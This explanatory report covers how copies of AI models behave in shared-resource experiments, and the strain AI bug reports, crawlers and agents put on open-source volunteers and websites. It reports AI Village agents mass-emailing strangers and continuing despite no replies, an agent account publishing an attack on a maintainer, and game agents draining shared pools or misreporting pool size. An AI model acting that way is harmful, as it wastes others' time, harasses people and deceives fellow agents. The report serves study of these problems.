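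This helps when every copy should do the same thing, such as taking 33 kg instead of 50, but it is a problem when the copies should act differently. Suppose a thousand instances each have to send a request to one of two servers, and each server can handle 600 at once. If choosing the first server earns even slightly higher approval, training teaches all thousand to choose it. If both choices earn equal approval, the choice depends on the model's habits, which the copies share. If two copies agree 83% of the time, about nine in ten make the same choice. About 900 requests then go to a server that can handle 600, even though a careful overseer would have approved each one.

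Giving the models a source of random numbers helped some of them. Agreement between copies fell to about half for three models, but copies of Gemma 4 still agreed in more than 90% of decisions in two of the three versions of the game.

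## What happens in experiments when many AI agents draw on one resource?

Groups of language-model agents often use up a shared resource, though how often depends heavily on the game's rules and the wording of the instructions. Most of the experiments derive from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

### The lake in GovSim

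In the fishing version of GovSim, five copies of one model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, and the program removes all five catches at once. It then makes each agent's catch public, and the agents discuss what to do. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which kills the lake and ends the run. In the other two versions, shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river, with the same arithmetic.

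Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models and measured the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, at 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others never made the resource last. Copies of Llama-3-8B took an average of 20 tons each in the first month, which together emptied the lake. If they had shown restraint, each would have taken 120 tons over the year.

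Those models are old now, but Piatti and colleagues' diagnosis is still useful. They suggest that most models failed because they could not work out what would happen if everybody was greedy. Adding one sentence that gave them the answer made the resource last significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the sentence specifies an amount and states that the stock will shrink next month if everyone catches more than that. The experimenters could calculate the amount because they knew that there were exactly five fishers.

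Letting the agents talk also helped, reducing overuse by 21%. Their restraint was fragile, however. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

### The same model under gentler rules

Some later results look much better, but newer models don't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever remained doubled each round, up to the original $120. When all four agents had equal powers, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run, without any discussion. The five included GPT-5 and o3, but also GPT-4o, which scored 53.3% in GovSim.

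The rules probably explain part of the difference. In GovSim, an agent's score is the amount it takes. In Borah's game, an agent that takes $3 gains $1 but gives up 75 cents, its quarter-share of the money it would otherwise have left in the pool. Its net gain is only 25 cents, even before counting the doubling of money left in the pool.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with four models and added a passage describing how the agents regarded one another before any interaction. With three agents, wholly friendly relations did clearly better than wholly hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with leaving the passage out, friendly wording helped some models and hurt others. Survival rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so comparing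 them across studies is risky.

Borah's game also has something close to a per-episode budget, a cap of $30 per agent per round, but four agents who each take the full $30 empty the pool in the first round. In a second version, one agent becomes a "boss" who has the same cap but moves last and sees what the others took. Adding the boss cut the survival rate by an average of 34.5% across eleven models. With a boss, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents went from surviving every run to surviving none, and lasted 4.4 rounds on average, even though no agent could exceed its cap.

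In a third version, a "king" could take everything the others had left, and the survival rate fell by 72.7%. It fell by 87.3% when the king could also misreport the size of the pool. In a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet its pool collapsed within two rounds when one copy was king, so ignorance of the arithmetic doesn't explain these collapses. One instance with wider permissions can undo the restraint of all the others, which is a reason not to assess copies by their average behaviour.

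### Four copies and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their energy-reserve experiment to find how much pressure on a resource it takes before restraint breaks down, which GovSim does not show. Each of four copies of a model runs a site that generates some of its own electricity. By day the site has 7.25 kWh to spare, which the agent can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night the site needs 10 kWh, of which the agent can switch off up to 3. After using its own stored power, each agent is 2.75 kWh short, so the four together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. Whatever the reserve can't supply has to come from the grid at a high price. The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts at 30, the level at which it refills fastest.

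The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They also said that the reserve was finite and that drawing it down heavily would reduce its capacity for everyone, including that agent, but they did not ask the agent to conserve. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected inflow, but they could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. They did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

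In the main experiment, the researchers held demand at 11 kWh and varied only the refill rate, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most the reserve could replace in a round. They ran each model ten times at each ratio. The table gives the average shortfall below the most productive reserve level, counting rounds above that level as zero.

| Demand divided by peak replacement | Peak replacement (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
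|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

At a ratio of 1.2, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak replacement. The average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model, and the agents eventually emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. An empty reserve doesn't refill by itself, and the agents never gave back enough to revive it. Rounds 13 to 24 accounted for more than 93% of the expensive grid power, so the agents that drained the reserve also paid for the grid power.

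The agents could have avoided this. At a ratio of 1.2, demand initially exceeded peak replacement by 1.83 kWh a round, and together the four agents could switch off 12 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that an ideal planner choosing one policy for all four agents would keep the reserve at or above its most productive level in all four conditions.

In a second calculation, each agent pursued only its own interest, and the weight it put on later rounds varied. If service in the next round counted for 95% as much as service now, the selfish agents also preserved the reserve. If it counted for 90%, they drained it, with shortfalls of 35.6% and 58.2% at the two scarce ratios, which is close to what the language models did. Because the discount compounds, service ten rounds away counts for 60% of its present value in the first case and 35% in the second. Selfishness therefore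 produces the collapse in this game only when combined with impatience.

This comparison shows little about how the models reached their decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate would all produce the same outcome. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall at the highest ratio from 45.5% to 10.2%, which suggests that poor planning was part of that model's problem. The extra effort made no clear difference to the other two models.

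They also connect the result to MONA's one-step training, arguing that a short horizon can prevent one agent from planning long-run harm and still let a population cause it. The experiment illustrates this point but doesn't test it, because nobody trained the models on short horizons for this purpose. It used ordinary models and prompted them to think about the whole run.

### From four agents to 256

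With only four agents, each one does a visible part of the damage. Larger groups normally take many more model calls to test, because every agent queries a model in every round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models write each strategy once, first in words and then as a program that could play as often as needed. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies under instructions to be collective-minded and 512 under instructions to be selfish.

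In the shared-resource game, each program takes either a single or a double share of the stock in each of 20 rounds. It can react to how many players took a single share in the previous round, but not to which ones did. If everyone takes a single share, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone takes a double share, nothing remains.

Under the growth rule, one agent that doubles its catch when the stock is full lowers the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. The harm from each such agent shrinks as the group grows, so a check that looks at one agent at a time detects less and less harm. If every agent doubles its catch, the stock is gone after one round, whatever the size of the group.

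Willis and colleagues scored each group from 0%, the lowest possible total reward, to 100%, the highest. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size when everyone used them. When most of the group was selfish, results got worse as the group grew. Gemini's collective strategies reached only 50% in groups of 64, even with no selfish players.

They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant, who tended to copy the model and instructions of users whose assistants earned more. When the assistants played in groups of four, 56% of the users ended up with collective instructions, and the score in the shared-resource game was 91%. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and the score was 15%. The likely reason is that a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators by chance, and their success attracts imitators. A group of 64 hardly ever consists entirely of cooperators.

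These numbers aren't forecasts. Real users don't choose an assistant only for its earnings, and Willis and colleagues found that the results depend on how strongly users favour higher earners. The programs also had only two actions and couldn't talk to each other or rewrite their strategies. But bad outcomes were more common in large groups in every variation of the experiment, and in two other games, where players contribute to a common fund or try to avert a disaster.

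### Agents that write their own rules

Agents that don't restrain themselves might do better with institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a version of GovSim. In each cycle, several candidates propose a policy for the resource and the other agents vote. The winner's policy guides the next harvest, and the winner can see what everyone actually took. Each agent still chooses its own catch, so the leader can only persuade. Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4% and the time the resource lasted by 128.6%.

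In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents can write binding laws. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that runs short with no savings left drops out for good. After each harvest, the agents talk and may draft laws as short programs, which can limit catches, fine agents, move fish between accounts or expel a member. A checker tests each law on a copy of the game and reports the effects. If a majority then votes for the law, it runs automatically in every later round.

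Eight recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral played each condition five times. In the easiest setting, the lake could yield 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35. The group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them. The improvement may be real, but it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons.

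In the hardest setting, the lake gradually shrank until it could yield only 28 units. Laws raised the success rate from 0% to 2.5%, or one run in forty. A limit on each agent's catch could not help, because five agents need 35 units in total however they share the fish, while four need exactly 28. When even the smallest useful amount of activity per agent adds up to too much, the remaining options are to have fewer agents or to find supplies elsewhere.

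Across all three settings, 16.9% of the agents' proposals would have expelled a member named in the checker's report, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals for catch limits. Rehm then varied how the ballot presented one such law. It won 8.3% of votes when the report named the member it would expel, and 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later and the report showed nobody leaving.

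Instructions had an even larger effect on how agents voted on their own removal. When the shortage was at its worst, 91% approved it after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. Because these models' willingness to sacrifice for the group varied so much with their instructions, a developer could not measure it once and rely on the result.

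Other changes helped more than the right to make laws. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised the success rate in the hardest setting to 27.5%, and most of those successes kept all five agents. Letting the models reason at length also raised it to 27.5%, but did so by leading them to draft and pass more expulsions. With a single ruler who needed no votes, the rate was 15.0%.

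### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests a per-episode penalty. The agents acted in one continuing run on a stock that never reset, and the experimenters did not train them on the task. The agents also lived on the resource, which gave them a reason to preserve it. Many deployed systems would lack that reason because the damage would fall on someone else. On the other hand, several of the prompts told agents to look after themselves, and some of the games gave them no way to communicate, so it's hard to say whether real deployments would do better or worse. The experiments do show that present-day models can be short-sighted about a shared stock even when they can see it declining and will be harmed by it.

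GovSim's lake could be modified to run a direct test. Developers would train an agent on single fishing trips, each starting from a full lake, rewarding it for fish and capping its catch at one ton per trip. They would then send it out repeatedly on a lake that doesn't reset. The test should leave out the discussion period and the sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes. *Theory of Scene* (2026) already uses a version of GovSim without either.

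The energy experiment suggests keeping the cap on each trip fixed and varying the number of trips a month. With 40, 50, 55 and 60 trips that each bring back the full ton, the monthly total would range from 0.8 to 1.2 times what the lake can replace. The lake would last indefinitely at 50 trips a month, but it would run out in the fourth month at 55 and in the third at 60, even though no trip exceeds the cap.

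A trained agent might do better than that by taking less as the lake empties. That restraint would have to come from before the training, so running the same model without the training would show whether the training had weakened it. Training a second group of agents with a penalty per ton instead of a cap would show whether the form of the limit matters.

Two further conditions would bring the test closer to deployment. In one, the agent can't see how many fish are left, just as a copy answering messages can't see how tired the recipient is. In the other, the fish feed a village other than the agents' own. If the agents stop limiting their catch when only outsiders would go hungry, then self-interest probably explains part of the better results in the existing experiments.

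Trips on the same lake affect one another, so the unit to count is the whole run. A handful of runs per condition would be too few to detect small differences. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used ten. Writing strategies as programs, as Willis and colleagues did, would make it practical to simulate thousands of trips, but it would replace the trained agent's decisions with prewritten code, so some runs should use the agent itself. The measure should be how far the fish stock is below its most productive level, because catch per trip can stay constant while the stock falls. At 60 trips a month, the lake starts its second month with 80 tons and its third with 40, yet every trip in the first two months catches a full ton.

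## What has the flood of AI-made reports and web requests done to shared services?

Volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who run small websites already deal with cumulative harm from AI systems, and some have published counts that show how the small harms add up. These cases aren't controlled tests, because outsiders don't know whether anyone trained the systems with a penalty or a cap on harm, and web crawlers are often ordinary programs that nobody trained.

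### Bug reports and volunteers' hours

Open-source projects publish their code and usually invite anyone to report security flaws. The shared resource is the time of the volunteers who check these reports. In March 2026, Axios quoted estimates from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at one time. If each report takes two to eight hours to check, as he supposed, three would take 6 to 24 hours, and two hundred would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or ten to forty weeks of full-time work.

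Bug reports now take less effort to send. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running autonomous agents, lets almost anyone set an agent to search projects for bugs and submit what it finds. Robinson told Axios that many senders can no longer answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January, ending rewards it had offered since April 2019. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) puts the earlier share at 15%. At 15%, curl's volunteers had to check about seven reports to find one real flaw, and at 5% they had to check twenty. By Robinson's figures, the time needed to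 find a real flaw would have risen from between 13 and 53 hours to between 40 and 160, though a bad report may take less time to dismiss than a good one takes to confirm.

A mistaken report breaks no rule. People sent them long before AI, and anyone judging a single report would see a polite message with an error in it. The sender loses nothing by being wrong, but volunteers lose the time they spend on the report. Seth Larson, who handles security reports for several Python projects, warned that such reports might drive maintainers away, according to thelibre.news' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025). Volunteers' time can therefore be depleted, like the fish in the lake, because a project loses all the future work of a volunteer who quits.

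### Closing the door to strangers

After a month, curl began accepting reports through the HackerOne platform again, but no longer paid for them. Stenberg told the Swedish news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that he had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". The project also blocks people who send bad reports and requires reporters to disclose any use of AI.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, gave maintainers more drastic options. Its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), dated 13 February, announced that they could switch off pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, or accept them only from collaborators who already have permission to edit. The announcement did not mention AI, but Geerling, who maintains more than 300 projects, sees the change as a response to AI-made contributions. In June, according to Visual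 Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026), GitHub let maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, and then let them allow only collaborators to report problems in a project's issue tracker.

Each of these settings also affects people who don't use AI. Switching off pull requests hides the existing ones from everyone. Restricting them to collaborators shuts out newcomers, who often become collaborators by having their pull requests accepted. The limit on open pull requests is less restrictive, but it applies to each account, so many accounts can still overwhelm a project.

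In August 2026, SourceHut (2026), a small code-hosting service, announced a ban on new code, tickets and emails written with language models, a few weeks after its competitor Codeberg said it would limit their use. SourceHut complained that AI-written projects tend to waste the shared computing time it provides for testing code, and that many are later abandoned. But it said its reasons were mainly political and ethical, so the ban is weak evidence of how much load these projects create. SourceHut relies on users' honesty and won't use automated detection. Projects that want to keep using AI have to move elsewhere.

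### The useful reports also take time

AI also finds real bugs. *How LLM agents endanger open-source projects* (Schiele, 2026) reports that two AI analysis tools that curl works with found more than 100 errors that other tools had missed. Axios reports that an agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. Even SourceHut concedes that language models find real bugs and have made open-source software sturdier.

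Because of these successes, penalising false reports would not be enough. Two hundred correct reports could also take 400 to 1,600 hours to check, plus the time to write the fixes, and Schiele notes that the volume can easily overwhelm the people who have to do this. Correct reports are still worth having, since attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws, but somebody has to check each one. A project that runs the tools itself can stop when it has enough to work on, while strangers' agents submit reports with no information about how many are already waiting.

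### Hundreds of thank-you notes

The best-documented case of agents wasting people's time came from AI Village, and nobody involved was after money. The project, run by the non-profit Sage, gives several AI agents computers and email accounts and sets them goals. On 22 December 2025 it asked ten of them to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could that week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, describes hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, many of them to well-known programmers. A language model wrote part of that account, so it may contain errors.

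Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed how Claude Opus 4.5 came to email Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The model found his email address by adding a few characters to the web address of a change he had made on GitHub. It wrote six paragraphs of praise, sent them, and checked that the number of sent messages had gone from 58 to 59. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the message he received.

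Under the instructions, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents carefully verified that each email had gone out, but they kept sending more despite the general lack of replies. On 26 December the operators told them not to write to anyone who hadn't written first. The agents obeyed, but by then they were preparing code contributions to open-source projects, which would have taken up similar people's time, so the operators had to forbid those too.

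Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, thought the emails had wasted very little time. He was probably right about his own project, since 300 emails at a minute each take five hours, but his estimate leaves out other operators who might set a similar goal. Their agents are also likely to choose the same people. In a few hours on Christmas Day, Claude wrote to or considered the creators of C#, Python, Go, JavaScript and Linux, and an agent outside AI Village might well choose much the same people. Because copies of a model make similar choices, they can concentrate harm on a few people, much as identical requests can overload one of two servers.

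AI agents have been emailing the security expert Bruce Schneier about security problems. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) suggests that the models learned from their training data that he is someone to write to about such problems, because people write to him too.

### Web pages and bandwidth

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that download web pages in bulk. Crawlers use up a website's bandwidth and computing power, along with the time of whoever keeps it running. The documentation host Read the Docs cut its traffic from 800 GB a day to 200 GB by blocking AI crawlers, and saved about $1,500 a month, thelibre.news reports. That comes to about 8 cents per gigabyte, so a one-megabyte page costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Willison quoted Read the Docs' complaint in 2024, so it describes the early part of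 the flood.

Wikipedia and its sister sites need more resources to serve some pages than others, as Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. When many people read the same article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy and can serve it with few resources. Crawlers also download articles that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to travel to a central data centre, which takes more resources. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic. On those figures, a bot produces more than three times as much of it per page view as a person.

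Crawlers also use up spare capacity. Mueller and colleagues found that Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated downloads. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched an old debate video that traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. People caused that surge, but higher everyday traffic from crawlers leaves less room for the next one. This is a threshold harm, like the log files on the shared disk.

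A reader objected beneath the article that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so a considerate company had no approved alternative. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that is available in bulk. Wikimedia's updated policy asks each operator to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that rate, a single operator can still download 270 GB a day, more than Read the Docs' total daily traffic after it blocked the crawlers.

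Crawlers are harder to stop on small code-hosting sites. Drew DeVault, who founded SourceHut, described requests from tens of thousands of addresses, each of which asked for a single page, often one that takes a lot of work to generate. Limits on requests per address don't help, because no address exceeds them. DeVault says the crawlers also ignored robots.txt, a file many sites publish to list pages crawlers should leave alone. The server can't tell which requests to refuse, because a single request that claims to come from an ordinary browser looks like a visitor's. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) argues that the AI companies could build more efficient ways to collect the data, but find it cheaper to let the sites pay.

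### Does 97% of the traffic come from AI companies?

Schiele cites LibreNews for the claim that up to 97% of the traffic on some open-source projects comes from AI companies' bots, but the evidence in the thelibre.news article is much narrower. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, had set up a test that visitors' browsers must pass to reach its code-hosting server. In about two and a half hours the server received 81,000 requests, and 3% of them passed. The other 97% may have come mostly from bots, but some could have come from people whose browsers failed the test or who gave up, and the test doesn't identify who runs a bot.

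The figure covers one server for part of one day. The rate was only about nine requests a second, so the number of requests matters less than how much work each one makes the server do.

Other measurements are lower and count different things. The operator of Diaspora, a social network, attributed 70% of requests to AI companies, based on the names the crawlers sent. Blocking AI crawlers cut Read the Docs' bandwidth use by 75%. At Wikimedia, all bots together made up about 35% of page views. It is reasonable to conclude that automated traffic dominates at some small sites, but not that AI companies generate 97% of it.

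It is also often unclear who is responsible. Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, reported requests from 1.3 million separate addresses within a couple of hours and blamed AI scraping. The administrator of another site replied that the flood on his own site looked more like a deliberate attack.

### What the defences cost visitors

The test on GNOME's server was Anubis, which Xe Iaso developed after Amazon's crawlers overloaded a personal code server. Before showing a page, Anubis has the visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle, called a proof of work, that takes far more computation to solve than to check. A browser that succeeds gets a cookie, which a forum member said in *Testing anubis to prevent LLM bots from taking down source.puri.sm* is valid for a week. A regular visitor therefore solves one puzzle a week, while a crawler that uses a new address and no cookie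 for every page has to solve one each time.

Anubis's puzzle probably takes too little computation to deter a large company. If a puzzle took one second, 1.3 million addresses would need about 360 hours of processor time, or fifteen days on one processor. Anubis may work mainly because many crawlers never attempt the puzzle. Mueller and colleagues found that only a fraction of Wikimedia's resource-intensive traffic ran the JavaScript code that ordinary browsers run. If that is why it works, Anubis will become less effective as crawlers behave more like browsers.

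Legitimate visitors have to wait. When many people opened the same GNOME link from a chatroom, Anubis set harder puzzles, and one person reported waiting a minute and another, on a phone, about two. GNOME has since announced that it will replace Anubis with a service from Fastly, one of its sponsors. Without Anubis, GNOME had restricted what logged-out visitors could see.

Other defences block or delay honest visitors too. An administrator for Fedora, a version of Linux, at one point blocked all of Brazil. Haskell, a programming-language project, had staff approve each new account by hand, which its *Placing GitLab behind Anubis* describes as adding considerable friction for contributors. These measures limit the total load, which no request-by-request rule did.

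### Operators' choices and agents' choices

Operators are responsible for nearly all of the harm from crawlers. A company decides how often its crawler returns, whether it obeys robots.txt and whether it gives its real name. An unknown part of the traffic may come from chatbots that look things up for users. That part would grow with the number of users even if no company changed a setting.

Money was a large part of the problem with the bug reports, so Stenberg ended the rewards in the hope of removing the incentive. The agents made reports easier to produce and more convincing, but the people submitting them chose to leave the checking to others.

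The agents had more influence in AI Village. The operators asked for as many acts as possible and supplied the email accounts, and Willison holds them responsible for letting agents write to strangers without human review. But the agents chose email, found the addresses and carried on without encouragement. The operators could have prevented the emails, since one instruction ended them. They might have given that instruction earlier, because agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists for a previous goal.

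In February 2026, a volunteer at Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, closed an AI agent's pull request, and the agent's account published an attack on him. Responsibility is harder to apportion in this case. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thinks the agent could have done this by itself but notes that a person could easily have told it to.

One email Schneier received suggests how operators come to overlook this sort of harm. The sender described itself as an instance of Claude with $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its operator had set three rules about using the operator's identity, forging documents and pretending to be human, but none limited how many strangers it could write to.

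## Does a small energy and water footprint per query mean a small footprint overall?

Every request to an AI system uses electricity, and usually some water, whatever the request is for. Companies have begun to publish how much a single request uses, which is a per-episode account if an episode is one prompt and its answer. Google's account is the most detailed. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

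Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 and its water consumption rose 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). These totals are compatible with the per-query figures because they count different things. Nobody outside Google can calculate one from the other without numbers the company hasn't published.

### How Google arrives at 0.24 watt-hours

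Elsworth and colleagues identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route requests. They added up the electricity used by the machines running each model over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts, rather than metering each prompt. The specialised AI chips account for 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in case of a surge add 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads together add 0.02 Wh.

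The measured footprint of a query depends on what is counted. Many earlier measurements covered little more than the AI chips. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same, and used only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, they got 0.10 Wh per prompt.

Their wider count still leaves out the user's own device, the outside network that carries the prompt, and the training of the model. Training is the hardest to add, because its share per prompt depends on how many prompts the model answers over its lifetime. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Spread over one billion prompts, that is 1.3 Wh per prompt, five times Google's figure. Spread over a billion prompts a day for a year, it is a negligible 0.0035 Wh. Bahi and colleagues add that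 developers have not fully disclosed the training energy of several recent leading models, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for those models.

Google metered the electricity but calculated the water, as Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. About 0.22 Wh of each prompt's energy reaches the computers, and Google's data centres consumed an average of 1.15 millilitres of cooling water per watt-hour in 2024. Multiplying the two gives about 0.25 millilitres per prompt, or 0.26 with unrounded figures. The calculation uses the same average whether a prompt is answered in a rainy region or a desert.

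### Water and carbon outside the count

Google did not include the water that power plants use for cooling and to make steam for their turbines. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, made this his main objection when he spoke to The Verge, and PC Gamer used his complaint as the title of its article, *'They're just hiding the critical information'*.

Estimates of the indirect water use missing from Google's figure differ widely. PC Gamer cites an International Energy Agency claim that 60% of data centres' water use is indirect, which would raise Google's figure from 0.26 to 0.65 millilitres per prompt. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report's estimate that generating electricity for American data centres in 2023 used about 12 times as much water as cooling them, which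 would raise it to 3.4 millilitres. Both ratios are averages over other companies' data centres, so they are only a guide to Google's.

Ren had a personal stake in the comparison. Elsworth and colleagues describe their five drops as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including 50 millilitres from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Ren co-wrote. That paper estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Ren says this included water used at power plants. Google therefore compared its cooling water alone with the upper end of an estimate that covered both cooling and power plants. Adding power plants to Google's figure gives perhaps 3 millilitres, so the difference in what was counted explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from comparing a 2020 model with a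 far more efficient one.

Google also plans to use air cooling at new data centres in places that are short of water. This would bring their cooling water close to zero, but air cooling uses more electricity than water cooling. Generating that electricity would use more water at power plants, which would offset some of the saving and which the per-prompt figure leaves out.

The carbon figure, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, raises a similar problem. In 2024, the power plants on the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the location-based figure. Google subtracts a credit for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, which gives a market-based figure of 94 grams. Elsworth and colleagues use 94, which comes to 0.023 grams for 0.24 Wh, and add 0.010 grams, mostly for manufacturing the hardware. With 345, the total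 would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam both argued for the location-based figure. The argument for the market-based figure is that Google's contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, which make the grid cleaner even if their electricity never reaches a Google building. The choice matters more for the company's total than for one prompt. According to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*, Google's emissions from its own operations and purchased energy fell by 2% in 2025 even though its electricity use grew by 37%. Axios reports that its total emissions rose 18%, largely because of the manufacture of AI hardware.

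### Why the median can't be multiplied

Ren and de Vries-Gao also objected that Google compared its median with their averages. A median is the middle value in an ordered list, so a few very large values hardly affect it. Google's median is slightly unusual. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and published that model's average.

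Suppose that of every 100 prompts, 60 go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, 35 go to a medium one that uses 0.5 Wh, and 5 go to a large one that uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh because more than half the prompts go to the small model. The 100 prompts use 79.5 Wh in total, so the mean is about 0.8 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 gives only 20 Wh, which misses about three-quarters of the electricity. The median would stay the same even if the large model used twice as much energy per prompt.

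Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of energy-intensive prompts, which varies considerably over time, would distort an estimate for a typical prompt. Calculating the total footprint requires the mean, which Google has not published. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) for her newsletter Sustainability by numbers, asked Google about Deep Research, a mode in which Gemini carries out long searches before it answers. Google could give her only the median across all text queries.

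Google's claim that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, from about 8 Wh, is also based on the median. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models and some of it to keeping machines busier. But a median can also drop when prompts move between models. If only 45 of the 100 prompts in the example had gone to the small model a year earlier, and 50 to the medium one, the median would have been 0.5 Wh. Moving 15 prompts from the medium model to the small one would then have cut the median by 60% and the mean by only 5%, with no model any more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues list smaller models among the causes, but do not say how much of the fall came from such a shift. Vahdat and Dean (2025) note in Google's own summary, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that no independent third party has verified the data.

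### A billion prompts a day

One billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 megawatt-hours daily, the output of a 10-megawatt generator running continuously. Over a year, that comes to about 0.09 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and that consumption by those specialising in AI rose 50%. The billion prompts a day would account for about 0.02% of the 485 TWh.

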